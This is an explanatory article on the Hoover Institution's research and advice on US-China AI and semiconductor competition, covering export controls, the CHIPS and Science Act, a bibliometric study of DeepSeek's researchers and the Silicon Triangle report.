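# The Hoover Institution on US-China technology competition and artificial intelligence

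## Who studies China's technology at Hoover, and the policies they write about

The Hoover Institution is a public policy research center at Stanford University in California, with a second office in Washington. Its fellows write on economics, history, government and national security. Since about 2018, a growing group of them has studied China's technology: how capable its artificial intelligence is, where its researchers trained, how much it depends on foreign chips, and how the United States should respond. Some of these fellows worked on China policy in the Trump and Biden administrations, so their work raises two separate questions, whether they are right about China's AI and whether anything they wrote has changed US policy.

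### An institute inside a university

Herbert Hoover, a Stanford graduate and later president of the United States, started the institution in 1919 as an archive of First World War material. Its mission comes from his 1959 statement to Stanford's trustees, which endorses private enterprise and a federal government that acts only where local government or the people cannot. According to Stanford Magazine's *A Hoover Handbook* (2021), the institution is designed to be more independent than the other institutes on campus. Its director reports directly to the university's president, and it has its own board. The Hoover Institution's *Overseers* page lists preserving the institution's independence "within the framework of Stanford University" among the board's duties.

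Hoover's funding is also mostly separate from Stanford's. Condoleezza Rice, Hoover's director, told Stanford's Faculty Senate in January 2021 that the university supplied less than 2 percent of Hoover's operating budget, chiefly for buildings. Gifts and endowment income covered the rest. The two institutions are more closely tied through their faculty. By Rice's figures, 66 percent of Hoover's senior fellows held tenure in Stanford departments. About a fifth of senior fellows fit no ordinary academic category, and many of those came from government or the military.

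Part of Rice's audience was hostile. More than 100 professors had signed a letter about Hoover fellows' statements on COVID-19, which they linked to a narrow focus and a predetermined point of view. According to Stanford University's *Stanford’s relationship to the Hoover Institution highlights Faculty Senate discussion* (2021), she replied that Hoover fellows give money equally to both parties, and that the institution "has a view" but does not dictate what its fellows conclude. Her reply is a fair guide to reading Hoover's China work, though the dispute was not about China. Hoover has declared values, but its fellows write under their own names and disagree with one another. The website of its main China program carries a notice that the opinions there belong to the authors.

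### The programs and their people

Hoover's present work on China grew out of *China's Influence & American Interests*, a 2018 report on how China exerted influence in American media, universities, think tanks and government, edited by the Hoover senior fellow Larry Diamond and Orville Schell of the Asia Society. The project on China's Global Sharp Power followed, with Diamond and Glenn Tiffert, a historian of modern China, as co-chairs. In an early 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, Tiffert defined sharp power as influence that is covert, coercive or corrupting, a formula he took from the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Turnbull. By then the project also tracked China's progress in critical technologies, and it had contributed to Hoover studies of AI and digital currencies and to *Silicon Triangle*, a long report on semiconductors. It also worked on research security, meaning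 measures to keep foreign governments from misusing or improperly acquiring research.

In October 2024 Hoover made the project part of a new Program on the US, China, and the World. Tiffert co-chairs it with Elizabeth Economy, a political scientist who came to Hoover from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in New York. He also leads Stanford's part in SECURE, a National Science Foundation program on research security. When Hoover announced the new program, it listed AI among the problems between the two countries that "defy straightforward solutions" and called China a "near-peer" rival. On the older project's page, Hoover had gone further, calling China "the most formidable competitor" that the United States and its partners have ever faced. This language is close to what may be called competitive framing, which describes AI policy chiefly as a contest that the United States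 must win against China. Both programs began with the premise that the two countries are rivals, so their output cannot also test that premise.

Hoover launched the Technology Policy Accelerator in June 2025 under Amy Zegart, a political scientist best known for her books on American intelligence agencies. Its scholars brief officials and testify to Congress, and it houses the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, a survey of new technologies that draws on more than 100 faculty members. Stanford University's *Hoover Institution launches Technology Policy Accelerator to guide U.S. innovation* (2025) reports that Zegart said at the launch that the work was "about action" as well as analysis. She also co-wrote Hoover's studies of the researchers behind DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose model surprised American investors in early 2025.

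Dan Wang belongs to a different unit, the Hoover History Lab. He wrote *Breakneck* (2025), a book about China's drive to build and engineer. From 2017 to 2023 he was a technology analyst for the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, living in Hong Kong, Beijing and then Shanghai. Few Americans who write about Chinese technology spent those years in the country. According to his Hoover Institution profile, he covered American technology restrictions, their effect on leading companies, and China's growing abilities in semiconductors and manufacturing for the firm.

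Several people at Hoover have also held government posts relevant to its influence. Rice, who was still director in October 2026, was secretary of state under George W. Bush. Matthew Pottinger spent four years on the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy, first as senior director for Asia and then, from 2019 to 2021, as deputy national security advisor. When Hoover announced his fellowship, it credited him with leading the Trump administration's work on its "shift on China policy". Matthew Turpin was the council's director for China in 2018 and 2019, while also advising the secretary of commerce on China. He is now a visiting fellow at Hoover and, according to the 21st Century China Center's *Matt Turpin* profile, a senior counselor at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the American military. Economy took leave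 from Hoover to serve as senior adviser for China at the Commerce Department from 2021 to 2023.

The Commerce Department issued the most important chip restrictions while Economy worked there. We can infer from her title that she had access to the people who made the decision, but not that she drafted the rule, argued for it or even liked it. In October 2023, a week or so after her return, she described her time in Washington to Peter Robinson, host of the Hoover Institution's interview program *Uncommon Knowledge*. She focused on her work enlisting American companies in the administration's plans for Asia, such as a digital training scheme that 14 of them joined.

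People also move from government to Hoover. Economy told Robinson that a "shadow government" of more traditional officials had operated alongside President Trump in his first term, and that many of its members were now at Hoover. She named Pottinger and Turpin, along with the former defense secretary James Mattis and the former national security adviser H.R. McMaster. So an essay by a Hoover fellow may resemble American policy because the fellow worked on the policy before writing the essay.

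### Economy's account of what China wants

Economy's book *The World According to China*, published in January 2022, most clearly shows the wider picture into which the arguments about technology fit. She argues that Xi Jinping, China's leader, wants to "reorder the world order". In the world he seeks, China has recovered the territory it claims, including Taiwan, and is the leading power in Asia. Other countries have aligned their political, economic and security interests with Beijing's. International law and institutions reflect Chinese norms, and China provides the technological infrastructure everyone else depends on. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' summary of her argument, *Xi Jinping Envisions a China-Centric World Order*, Xi uses the appeal of China's market and its military power to induce or coerce other states, and uses Chinese officials' positions in the United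 Nations and similar bodies to write his preferences into their rules.

Abroad, this plan includes the Digital Silk Road, the branch of China's overseas infrastructure program that covers telecommunications and data networks, and a campaign to shape technical standards and internet governance. Economy told Robinson that if China set technology standards globally, American companies would become "second tier players", and that they would struggle even more if Chinese firms laid the fiber-optic cable and dominated cloud computing, satellites and online commerce. At home, she treats the technology sector as part of the leadership's answer to the economic troubles it expects in the coming decade.

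She does not think the plan is going especially well. Coercive diplomacy has lost Beijing goodwill, and its infrastructure projects have brought debt, pollution and protest to many host countries. By October 2023 she judged that Chinese leaders had become less certain that the West was declining.

A longtime China analyst who reviewed the book in June 2022 for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* called Economy one of the more balanced observers in a heated field. The reviewer also thought her lack of access to China held her back, because most of her interviews with Chinese nationals were either old or with well-known people whose views were already familiar. That weakness matters less for Xi's aims, which he has announced in long speeches, than it would for a judgment about what Chinese laboratories can do, and his aims are poor evidence of that. The book gives Economy's personal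 view rather than Hoover's position. She wrote it at the Council on Foreign Relations, before she entered government, and some of her present colleagues see Xi differently. When Robinson read her remarks by the Hoover historians Stephen Kotkin and Frank Dikötter, who both stress that China's rulers are Leninists, she answered that Xi is certainly an imperialist but that little about him is distinctly communist.

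### Chips, export controls and the CHIPS and Science Act

Most of the policy that Hoover's fellows argue over concerns semiconductors, because training and running large AI models takes many advanced chips. To train a model, engineers run enormous quantities of text or images through it and adjust its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, a little at a time. Each calculation is simple, but training requires a vast number of them. An advanced chip does thousands at once, and a developer links many thousands of chips to share the job. The links matter almost as much as the chips, because processors sit idle while they wait for one another's results. Running the finished model for users takes more chips again. This computing power is usually called compute.

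Compute is also the ingredient of AI that a government can most easily withhold, because ideas can be published and software copied, but chips must be manufactured, and very few companies can do that. The American company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, including China's supply, on machines from a handful of firms in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Economy warned Robinson that China's dependence on TSMC might not stop Beijing from attacking Taiwan, since its claim to the island is about sovereignty.

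Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers, or require a license for it. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls, issued a set aimed at China's advanced computing. Sellers now needed a license to ship China any chip that reached both of two thresholds, one for calculating speed and one for the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the standard chips for training large models, reached both. The bureau extended the rule to chips that foreign factories, including TSMC's, make with American technology. It also restricted the sale of chipmaking equipment to Chinese plants that produce advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping such plants without a license. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market whose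 slower links kept them below the second threshold. The bureau restricted those versions too in October 2023, and has revised the rules several times since.

The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors. Of that, $39 billion was for subsidies to companies that build or expand chip plants in the United States, and most of the rest was for research and development. The Commerce Department awards the subsidies, and recipients must agree to limits on expanding advanced production in China. The act also created a tax credit worth 25 percent of what a company invests in a new plant. In July 2025, Congress raised the rate to 35 percent for plants that enter service after the end of that year. The science part of the act authorized far larger sums for federal research agencies, but these are only ceilings, and Congress has to approve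 the money separately.

Hoover's fellows disagree about these measures. Niall Ferguson, another historian there, has written that the Biden administration "aims to halt technological progress in China", and has compared cutting off high-end chips with cutting off Japan's oil in 1941. Economy rejected the comparison when Robinson put it to her, arguing that Beijing's designs on Taiwan long predate any dispute over chips. She had just left the Commerce Department, which runs both the CHIPS and Science Act programs and the technology controls. She praised the act as necessary investment, said the controls would fail unless allies joined them, and faulted the administration for lacking a clear objective beyond "managed competition".

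### Three kinds of evidence, and three tests of influence

The fellows base their claims about China on very different kinds of evidence. Some claims come from counts of researchers in bibliometric studies, which draw conclusions from publication records such as authorship, citations and affiliation (the institution an author names on a paper). Anyone with the same records can repeat the count. It can show where a laboratory's staff studied and whether they ever worked abroad, but not why their model performs well or whether they would have stayed in America if offered a job.

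Expert judgment can address questions that counting can't settle, such as how Beijing will respond if it loses access to chips. Its value depends on what the expert has seen and how accurate their earlier forecasts were. When informed colleagues at one institution disagree, as Economy and Ferguson do, the facts probably support more than one interpretation.

Researchers also use published documents, such as papers, funding acknowledgments and institutional records, to establish, for example, that an American university worked with a Chinese laboratory tied to the military. Done well, this proves that a link existed, but the documents seldom show whether it did any harm.

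Claims of influence on policy need their own tests, because think tanks have every reason to make them and officials have little reason to keep track. The simplest test is whether the advice came before the policy took shape, which can be well before anyone signs it. For example, Congress authorized subsidies for chip plants in January 2021 but funded them only in August 2022, so a paper calling for them in early 2022 would have joined an existing campaign. Timing also counts against any claim that Hoover taught Washington to see China as a rival. The Trump administration wrote in its 2017 National Security Strategy that China challenges American power, a year before Diamond and Schell's report and well before Hoover opened its newer programs.

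The next test is whether the advice resembles the policy in detail. Thousands of people have urged Washington to compete with China, so agreement at that level proves nothing. A shared threshold, definition or unusual mechanism would be much stronger evidence. Economy's book came out nine months before the October 2022 controls, so it passes on timing. But it recommended that the United States live up to its own values at home, support them abroad and build broader coalitions, and nobody could derive a chip-speed threshold from that. Advice can also be specific but come too late. In July 2025 Economy and Zegart recommended, among other things, a national computing infrastructure for universities, according to the Hoover Institution (2025). That is specific enough to match against government programs, but the National Science Foundation had already opened a pilot of one in January 2024.

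Credit from officials is the hardest test of influence to pass. A citation in a rule, a committee report that adopts a recommendation by name, or a former official's account of what changed minds would each be strong evidence. An invitation to testify is weaker evidence, since committees often invite witnesses who already agree with them. Credit is also biased, because officials may thank a friendly institution out of courtesy and may use an unfriendly one's ideas without saying so. A lack of credit therefore leaves influence unproven but doesn't rule it out.

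## What counts of DeepSeek's researchers show about China's AI talent

While most of the debate over DeepSeek's January 2025 releases was about chips and training costs, Zegart and Johnston (2025) studied the company's researchers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. (Emerson Johnston was then a master's student in international policy at Stanford.) They reported that more than half of DeepSeek's authors had never studied or worked outside China, and that most of those who had spent time in the United States had gone back. They updated the count in June 2026. The finding about homegrown researchers holds up fairly well, but the one about returnees is much weaker, because Zegart and Johnston probably confused some researchers with other people and could not include those who stayed in America.

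### How Zegart and Johnston traced the authors

They merged the author lists of the five technical papers that DeepSeek released between January 2024 and early 2025 into one list of 223 names. They found profiles for 211 of them in OpenAlex, a free catalog of research publications run by the nonprofit OurResearch. Each profile lists a person's papers, citation counts, and institutional affiliations by year. Ten profiles had no institution, which left 201 people with a usable history.

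Custom scripts converted each researcher's affiliation history into a route between countries. For example, someone affiliated with Peking University in 2018, Stanford in 2020 and Peking University again in 2022 would be recorded as moving from China to the United States and back, with one year in the United States and a current location in China.

Of the 201 researchers, 197 had been affiliated with a Chinese institution at some point, and 111 had never been affiliated with one elsewhere. Forty-nine had some tie to an American institution, which lasted a single year for 31 of them, two to four years for nine, and five years or more for the other nine. By 2025, 171 of the 201 were in China and 15 were in the United States. Zegart and Johnston identified a "Key Team" of 31 people who had co-written all five papers. Half of the 28 with known histories had spent time abroad, eight of them in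 the United States, so the Key Team was, if anything, slightly more international than the rest.

Publication records do not fully show where people have lived. A master's degree abroad does not appear in them if the student published nothing there, so the data cannot support the claim that someone "never left China". The list also includes people who are not researchers. On the paper for DeepSeek's V3 model, 47 of the 197 authors worked only in data annotation, business or compliance.

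### The 2026 update

Johnston and Zegart later added two papers, on the V3.2 and V4 models. In a Hoover Institution (2026) summary, they wrote that the previous year's findings hold and that "most have sharpened".

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever in China | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
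| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Unknown histories | 22 | 85 |
| Possible China-only share of all authors | 50–60% | 41–65% |

In the update, the share of researchers with China-only histories fell slightly, and the share with American ties rose by about five points. If the two years are comparable, the update added 70 people with known histories, 31 of whom (44 percent) had an American tie. DeepSeek may have found it easier to hire returnees once it was famous, or OpenAlex may have attached more foreign papers to names already on the list. The totals aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

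In the bottom row of the table, the China-only share of all 356 authors ranges from 41 percent (145 authors), if none of the 85 with unknown histories worked only in China, to 65 percent (230 authors), if all of them did. This range is more than twice as wide as in 2025, and its lower end is below half, so "over half" is no longer certain, though it is probably still true. In 2025 Zegart and Johnston noted that the ten people whose profiles listed no institution had very few publications and were likely junior staff, and junior staff at a Chinese company have mostly trained in China.

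Comparisons between the years are also shaky because the update used what its authors call a stricter criterion for including people, which Hoover's summary does not define. The pool of authors grew by 133 despite the stricter rule, which makes the growth more impressive. But the rule could have moved the percentages in either direction, and only a recount of the original five papers under the new rule would show how.

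According to the update, 31 people appear on all seven papers, the same number as in the original Key Team, who appeared on all five. Anyone on all seven must also have been on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people. Yet Fuli Luo, one of the original 31, is missing from the author list of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report on its V4 model. Either the new rule changed who counted as an author of the earlier papers, or one of the totals is wrong. The same list marks three more of the original team as departed, which leaves 27 still there. That is high retention for a company whose staff rivals would like to hire.

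Johnston and Zegart also report that 70.3 percent of "internationally mobile contributors" ended up in China. The summary doesn't give the size of this group, but it can't be the 126 people with any foreign affiliation or the 80 with an American one, because no whole number of people in either group comes to 70.3 percent. In 2025 the comparable figure, for people with American ties, was nearly 70 percent, so little seems to have changed.

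### Namesakes in the records

OpenAlex uses software to match papers to people, which is difficult because many Chinese researchers share a name once it is written in the Latin alphabet. The 2025 paper's list of American institutions suggests that the software often matched papers to the wrong person. The list includes Boston Children's Hospital, the MD Anderson Cancer Center, Pfizer, and Zero to Three, a nonprofit concerned with infants and toddlers, all as supposed past or present affiliations of people who build language models. Dejian Yang of the Key Team is recorded as having a past affiliation with the British arm of Pharmaron, a drug-research contractor. Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder, is shown moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although he earned his degrees at Zhejiang University and made his career in China.

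These errors matter most among the nine people with five or more years in America. The paper names three of them, including Minghua Zhang and Zhenda Xie. It lists Zhang with more than a decade at Stony Brook University in New York, where an atmospheric scientist of that name has long been a professor. It lists Xie with eight years divided between the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, a professional society for optics, which fits a physicist of the same name who works on quantum optics at Nanjing University. DeepSeek does have people with both names on its staff, but the careers listed are probably those of other people.

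The V4 author list supports the same conclusion. Zegart and Johnston gave Ruiqi Ge, Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang as examples of researchers who went from China to the United States and stayed. A year later, DeepSeek listed Ge and Peiyi Wang as current team members and only Bingxuan Wang as departed. Ge and Peiyi Wang may have moved back in the meantime, but Peiyi Wang had also co-written all five of the earlier papers, which would have been unusual for someone at Boston College.

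Mistakes like these mostly credit people with foreign experience they don't have, so the true China-only share is probably higher than 53.5 percent and the paper's main claim still holds. Its claims about the American-trained group are less certain, because it is unclear how many of the 80 people in it ever worked in America.

### Why returnees fill the sample

Even perfect records would not show how well America retains Chinese researchers, because everyone in the study helped write a paper for a Chinese company. A student from Beijing who earned a doctorate at Stanford and then joined Google would almost never appear. The sample therefore leaves out most of the people whom American institutions kept, and it would show a high rate of return even if nine in ten Chinese graduates stayed in the United States. Measuring retention would require starting with everyone who trained in America and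 tracking their later careers. Zegart and Johnston's evidence supports the claim that some American-trained people work at DeepSeek, but they went further and wrote that those who train in the United States "are not retained".

The claim that a longer stay in America did not predict whether people remained there is even weaker. It relies on 13 people who spent five or more years in the country, of whom "most" returned, meaning at least seven. The 2025 paper gave exact figures: six of its nine long-stayers had left. With so few people, that result is compatible with a true rate of leaving anywhere from about 30 to 93 percent. The data would look much the same whether long stays made people more or less likely to settle.

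Broader counts of researchers support the general worry about China's AI talent better than the count of DeepSeek's researchers does. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, the think tank Carnegie China found that 40.6 percent of top AI researchers worked in China in 2025, up from 27.1 percent three years earlier. The American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent. Because these figures cover both countries, they can show a shift between them. They also make it harder to dismiss Zegart and Johnston's conclusion just because their own sample can't establish it.

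DeepSeek is only one company, and other Chinese developers took different routes. Yang Zhilin, who founded the Beijing company Moonshot, completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019 and had interned at Google and Meta. *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Apple wanted to hire him, but he went home to start a business. His case is an example of talent returning to China from the United States, and it counts against the claim that China develops its AI talent independently. Some later accounts miss this distinction. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech and what the US is overlooking* describes DeepSeek's model as the work of a team "entirely educated in China", which overstates the evidence, since one study found that about a quarter of the authors had American ties.

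### Citations and skill

The 2025 paper also used citation counts to dispute the idea that DeepSeek had succeeded with untested young people. The 211 authors with profiles averaged 1,059 citations each, with a median of 249, and the Key Team averaged 1,554, with a median of 501. For comparison, Zegart and Johnston looked up the 265 researchers listed on OpenAI's paper about the safety of its o1 model, who averaged 4,403, with a median of 338. They concluded that many of DeepSeek's central contributors were better published and more consistently cited.

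That conclusion compares DeepSeek's 31 most consistent contributors with everyone on OpenAI's list. Across the two full lists, OpenAI is ahead on both the average and the median, though DeepSeek leads narrowly on the median h-index, by 7 to 6. (A researcher has an h-index of 7 if seven of their papers have at least seven citations each.) OpenAI was the study's only comparison group. Without figures for Google, Alibaba or an ordinary university department, it is hard to say whether DeepSeek's numbers are unusual for an AI company.

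By 2026 the median citation count for all DeepSeek authors had risen from 249 to 681, and the Key Team's had reached 1,200. Johnston and Zegart put the team's earlier median at roughly 700, though their first paper gave 501. They acknowledge that the rise partly reflects how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's 2025 work. A paper with 200 authors adds its citations to all 200 records, including those of annotators and compliance staff, so one famous paper can raise the whole company's median even if no one has become more capable. OpenAlex also inflates the figures when it merges the records of people who share a name. The 80 people with American ties average 4,108 citations, which Johnston and Zegart read as a sign that this group is the most accomplished, but the average would also be high if OpenAlex had merged a few young engineers with senior professors.

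Citations measure how much other scholars use published work. Much of the skill in building a large model is in keeping thousands of chips busy, cleaning data and fixing failed training runs, and people who are very good at this may have published almost nothing.

### Where Chinese models stand in late 2026

The quality of DeepSeek's models is better evidence of its staff's ability than their citations are, though other things also affect model quality. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. By DeepSeek's account, V4 scored slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests, which suggested that it trailed the best American models by three to six months. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which The Straits Times said ranked alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

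American companies have since released stronger models. As of December 2026, the best public models are American, while the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind them. The leading American companies also have better models that they have not released, so their lead is probably larger than a comparison of public models would show. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found, in a November 2026 joint report with the House's select committee on China, that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that no American open-weight model matches their price and performance.

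Talent is only one explanation for this record. The committees concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A developer can do this by collecting a stronger model's answers in bulk and training its own model on them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that the White House's science office had accused foreign groups, most of them Chinese, of doing so on a large scale. Such copying still takes capable engineers, and it would not explain the methods DeepSeek describes in its V4 report for handling very long texts efficiently. But it does make a model's quality weaker evidence of how well its developers were educated. On the other hand, Chinese developers are short of compute, and a team with fewer chips may need more skill to reach the same result.

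### The advice, and who has used it

Zegart and Johnston concluded that export controls and spending on compute cannot protect America's lead by themselves. They want the United States to compete "much more aggressively" to attract and keep foreign researchers, and to improve science and mathematics teaching in its schools. They repeated this in May 2025 in a short brief for policymakers, *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*. (The brief gives the share of authors with a Chinese affiliation as 89 percent, while the original paper gives 98.) By 2026 they had divided the problem into researchers who train in America and then leave, and researchers trained in China who never come. In September 2026 they followed with the Hoover Institution's *The 2026 US Talent Report*, which examines America's own supply of scientists and engineers and warns that America's advantages over China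 are narrowing rapidly.

The advice is sensible, but the counts support little of it. DeepSeek's author lists provide no evidence about American schools. The case for retaining more foreign graduates relies on the figures for returnees, which are the part of the study most likely to be distorted by researchers sharing a name and by the choice of sample. Better evidence might well support the same policy. The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* rejects the idea of a zero-sum race for individual scientists, but it also treats openness to foreign talent as America's chief strength and argues that recent limits on access risk hurting American research more than China's. If Zegart and Johnston are right that China can now train such researchers at home, keeping Chinese students out would deny China less than it once did, though the security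 risks are a separate question.

Two days after the work was published, the Washington Times (2025) quoted its warning about a permanent talent lead. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of reverse brain drain in China's AI sector* reported its main figures to readers in the technology industry. Hsiao (2026) also covered the update in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, for the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes.

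No comparable evidence shows that Congress or a federal agency has used either version. The advice would also be hard to trace, because many others had called for better schools and friendlier visas long before 2025. The House committees' report of November 2026 was an obvious place for the argument to appear, since it tries to explain how Chinese models became so good. Its findings emphasize extraction, state support and low prices. Its recommendations fall under five headings, none of which mentions talent: an American open-weight alternative, tracking the use of Chinese models, sharing threat information, penalties for extraction, and lasting rules with allies.

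## Expert judgment on chips, export controls and the AI race

Hoover's most detailed advice on chips comes from *Silicon Triangle* (Diamond, Ellis and Schell, 2023), which reports a working group's 18-month study of how semiconductors tie the United States, Taiwan and China together. The group wanted tighter export controls than Washington had at the time, above all on chipmaking machines. Evidence from 2026 gives the emphasis on machines some support, because China's supply of compute now depends heavily on how many chips it can make itself. There is much less evidence that the report changed American policy, most of which was already under way.

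### How the group reached its conclusions

Hoover and the Asia Society's Center on US-China Relations convened the group in the fall of 2021. More than two dozen economists, strategists, engineers and former officials held over a dozen roundtables and review meetings. In August 2022 the group visited Taiwan and, according to the Hoover Institution, met President Tsai Ing-wen, her cabinet and leaders of the chip industry. Members also imagined four versions of the year 2032, from "Cold War 2.0" to "Great-Power Happy Hour", and asked which policies would make sense in each.

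The Hoover Institution's *Working Group Participants* lists Pottinger, Turpin, McMaster, Zegart, Tiffert and Ferguson. It does not list Economy, who was then in government, or Wang, who was still at Gavekal Dragonomics. Several members had inside knowledge of the industry and a stake in it. Jimmy Goodrich was a vice president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose companies stood to gain from subsidies and lose sales because of export controls. Philip Wong, a Stanford engineer, was still advising TSMC as its chief scientist.

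Some members signed their own chapters, which are better evidence of individual views than the conclusion, which the three editors wrote. The editors stressed ideas that had broad support and marked a few disagreements with phrases such as "some in our working group". They published no vote, and Hoover cautions that taking part "does not imply endorsement of all arguments". A reader cannot tell, for example, whether Ferguson, who has likened the chip controls to an oil embargo, agreed with the advice to extend them.

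### Dependence on Taiwan, and China's weak position

The group worried most about the concentration of chip production. TSMC made more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, while America's share of all chip production had fallen from 37 percent in 1999 to 12 percent. Taiwan also imports its fuel. It kept about forty days of coal and ten of natural gas, and TSMC used 5 percent of the island's electricity, so a blockade could stop the chip plants without damaging them.

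The editors did not think America could make all its chips at home. TSMC's leaders estimated that an advanced plant costs about 50 percent more to run in the United States. They attributed perhaps half of the difference to the lack of nearby suppliers, spare equipment and experienced workers. The editors therefore treated domestic production as insurance. They wanted subsidies for a modest amount of new capacity and a 25 percent tax credit for companies that hold more than 45 days' worth of chips. They also wanted visas for every foreign student who completes a graduate degree in science or engineering at an American university. Zegart later recommended something similar after studying DeepSeek.

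They judged that China was starting from a relatively weak position. Tiffert called his chapter "China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism" and devoted part of it to what had held the industry back. The editors were more worried about older chips, the kind in cars and appliances, because subsidized Chinese firms could sell them below cost and drive out competitors. They also predicted that Beijing would pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington did and might produce surprises. That forecast has held up well, as Imran Khalid (2026), in *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, cites an analysis that found China's makers of chip equipment far more mature than seemed plausible a few years earlier.

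### The advice on export controls

Every member accepted some controls on American technology. Some wanted broad controls. Others wanted them only for technology that is hard to copy or directly affects security, because banning sales of something China can reproduce mostly deprives American firms of customers.

The detailed proposals are in the Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations*. They start from a flaw in the October 2022 controls: Washington acted before the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make competing equipment, had agreed to do the same. The controls also did little to stop foreign firms from selling components to Chinese toolmakers, which bought machines in pieces and tried to assemble them. Members proposed two ways to bring allies in:

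- **A small, discreet club.** Its model was COCOM, the informal committee through which Western allies coordinated their export bans during the Cold War. National security advisers from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan would agree on a goal, such as keeping China from making chips below 16 nanometers, and each country would choose its own means. (Chipmakers label generations in nanometers, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips.)
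- **A larger formal regime.** It would replace the Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's successor, in which every member, including Russia, has a veto. Israel and Taiwan would join, and the regime would cover other critical technologies as well as chips.

A small export-control group looks easier to build, because three countries supply most of the key chipmaking machines. A larger group could close more gaps, but it would need a way to act when members disagree, which the Wassenaar Arrangement lacks.

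The editors also wanted more money and staff for the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which at times reportedly had only two officers in China checking how buyers used American goods. But they thought such checks were hopeless, and wrote that officials should presume China will divert any sensitive technology it can. They wanted to extend the strictest blacklist to the subsidiaries and affiliates of listed Chinese companies, and to China's own toolmakers.

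The most disputed proposal was to block equipment for making chips at 28 nanometers, well behind the leading edge. In the concluding chapter, the editors call this "controversial" and attribute it to some members. In the executive summary, which far more officials will have read, they list it among the steps the United States should consider, without mentioning the disagreement. China could already make such chips, so the aim was to stop it from making them cheaply enough to flood the market. This is largely an economic goal. The editors partly acknowledge this, writing that "what is economic today could become security tomorrow", a standard by which almost any industry could qualify for controls.

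Critics had already objected to limits of this kind. ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) presents the argument that restricting older equipment would hurt American firms and do little to slow Chinese innovation. ITIF, one member's own institute, took a similar position. Its *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) says that subsidizing chipmakers while cutting their sales is like subsidizing tobacco farmers while taxing cigarettes. The editors replied that factories outside China were waiting years for the same machines and might buy what China could not, a reply that holds only while demand outside China stays strong.

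### Where Hoover's fellows differ

Pottinger is the strongest advocate of controls among them. In January 2026 he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the Trump administration was wrong to let Nvidia sell its H200, a successor to the H100, to China. In his chapter of *Silicon Triangle*, he calls for a "COCOM 2.0" and presents chips as a way to prevent war by making Beijing less confident that it could win one.

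Economy's support for export controls is more conditional. She said in 2023 that controls would fail without allies, and she has since put more emphasis on persistence at home. In a December 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, she complained that America develops technologies and then drops them, citing solar power, which President Carter promoted and President Reagan abandoned. She noted that China was already putting state money into semiconductors in 1996.

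Zegart argues that policy relies too heavily on compute and neglects talent, which does not conflict with Pottinger's case for controls. Turpin, who approached the subject through trade, wrote the chapter on Chinese subsidies with Robert Daly of the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. They discussed five likely responses from Beijing: more investment and workarounds, both of which have clearly happened, along with courting America's allies, stalling and shaping the public story.

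Wang disagrees with Pottinger more directly. His 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay "China's Sputnik Moment?", written before he joined Hoover, argued that American restrictions had helped Beijing. China's government had long wanted its companies to buy Chinese components, but the companies preferred better foreign ones. Once Washington cut them off, they had a commercial reason to help domestic suppliers improve. *Silicon Triangle* answered that Beijing was already doing everything it could to become self-sufficient, which is true of the government but doesn't address Wang's argument about the companies.

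### The controls against the evidence of 2026

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is improving but remains far behind Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because export controls limit its most important ways of growing. This counts against the view that the controls have mainly strengthened China's chip industry.

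In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. The study compares two sites rather than two countries, and it cannot show how Huawei would have done without export controls. Still, China has plenty of electricity and strong reasons to build, so a shortage of good chips is the most likely explanation for the gap.

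Chinese developers are learning to use the chips available to them. DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported in December 2026. Answering users' questions is less demanding than training a leading model, so this shows that the chips are useful but not that China has enough of them. It also suggests caution about declaring American restrictions a success. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on the lessons of COCOM, notes that commentators once called American sanctions on Huawei a "lethal blow".

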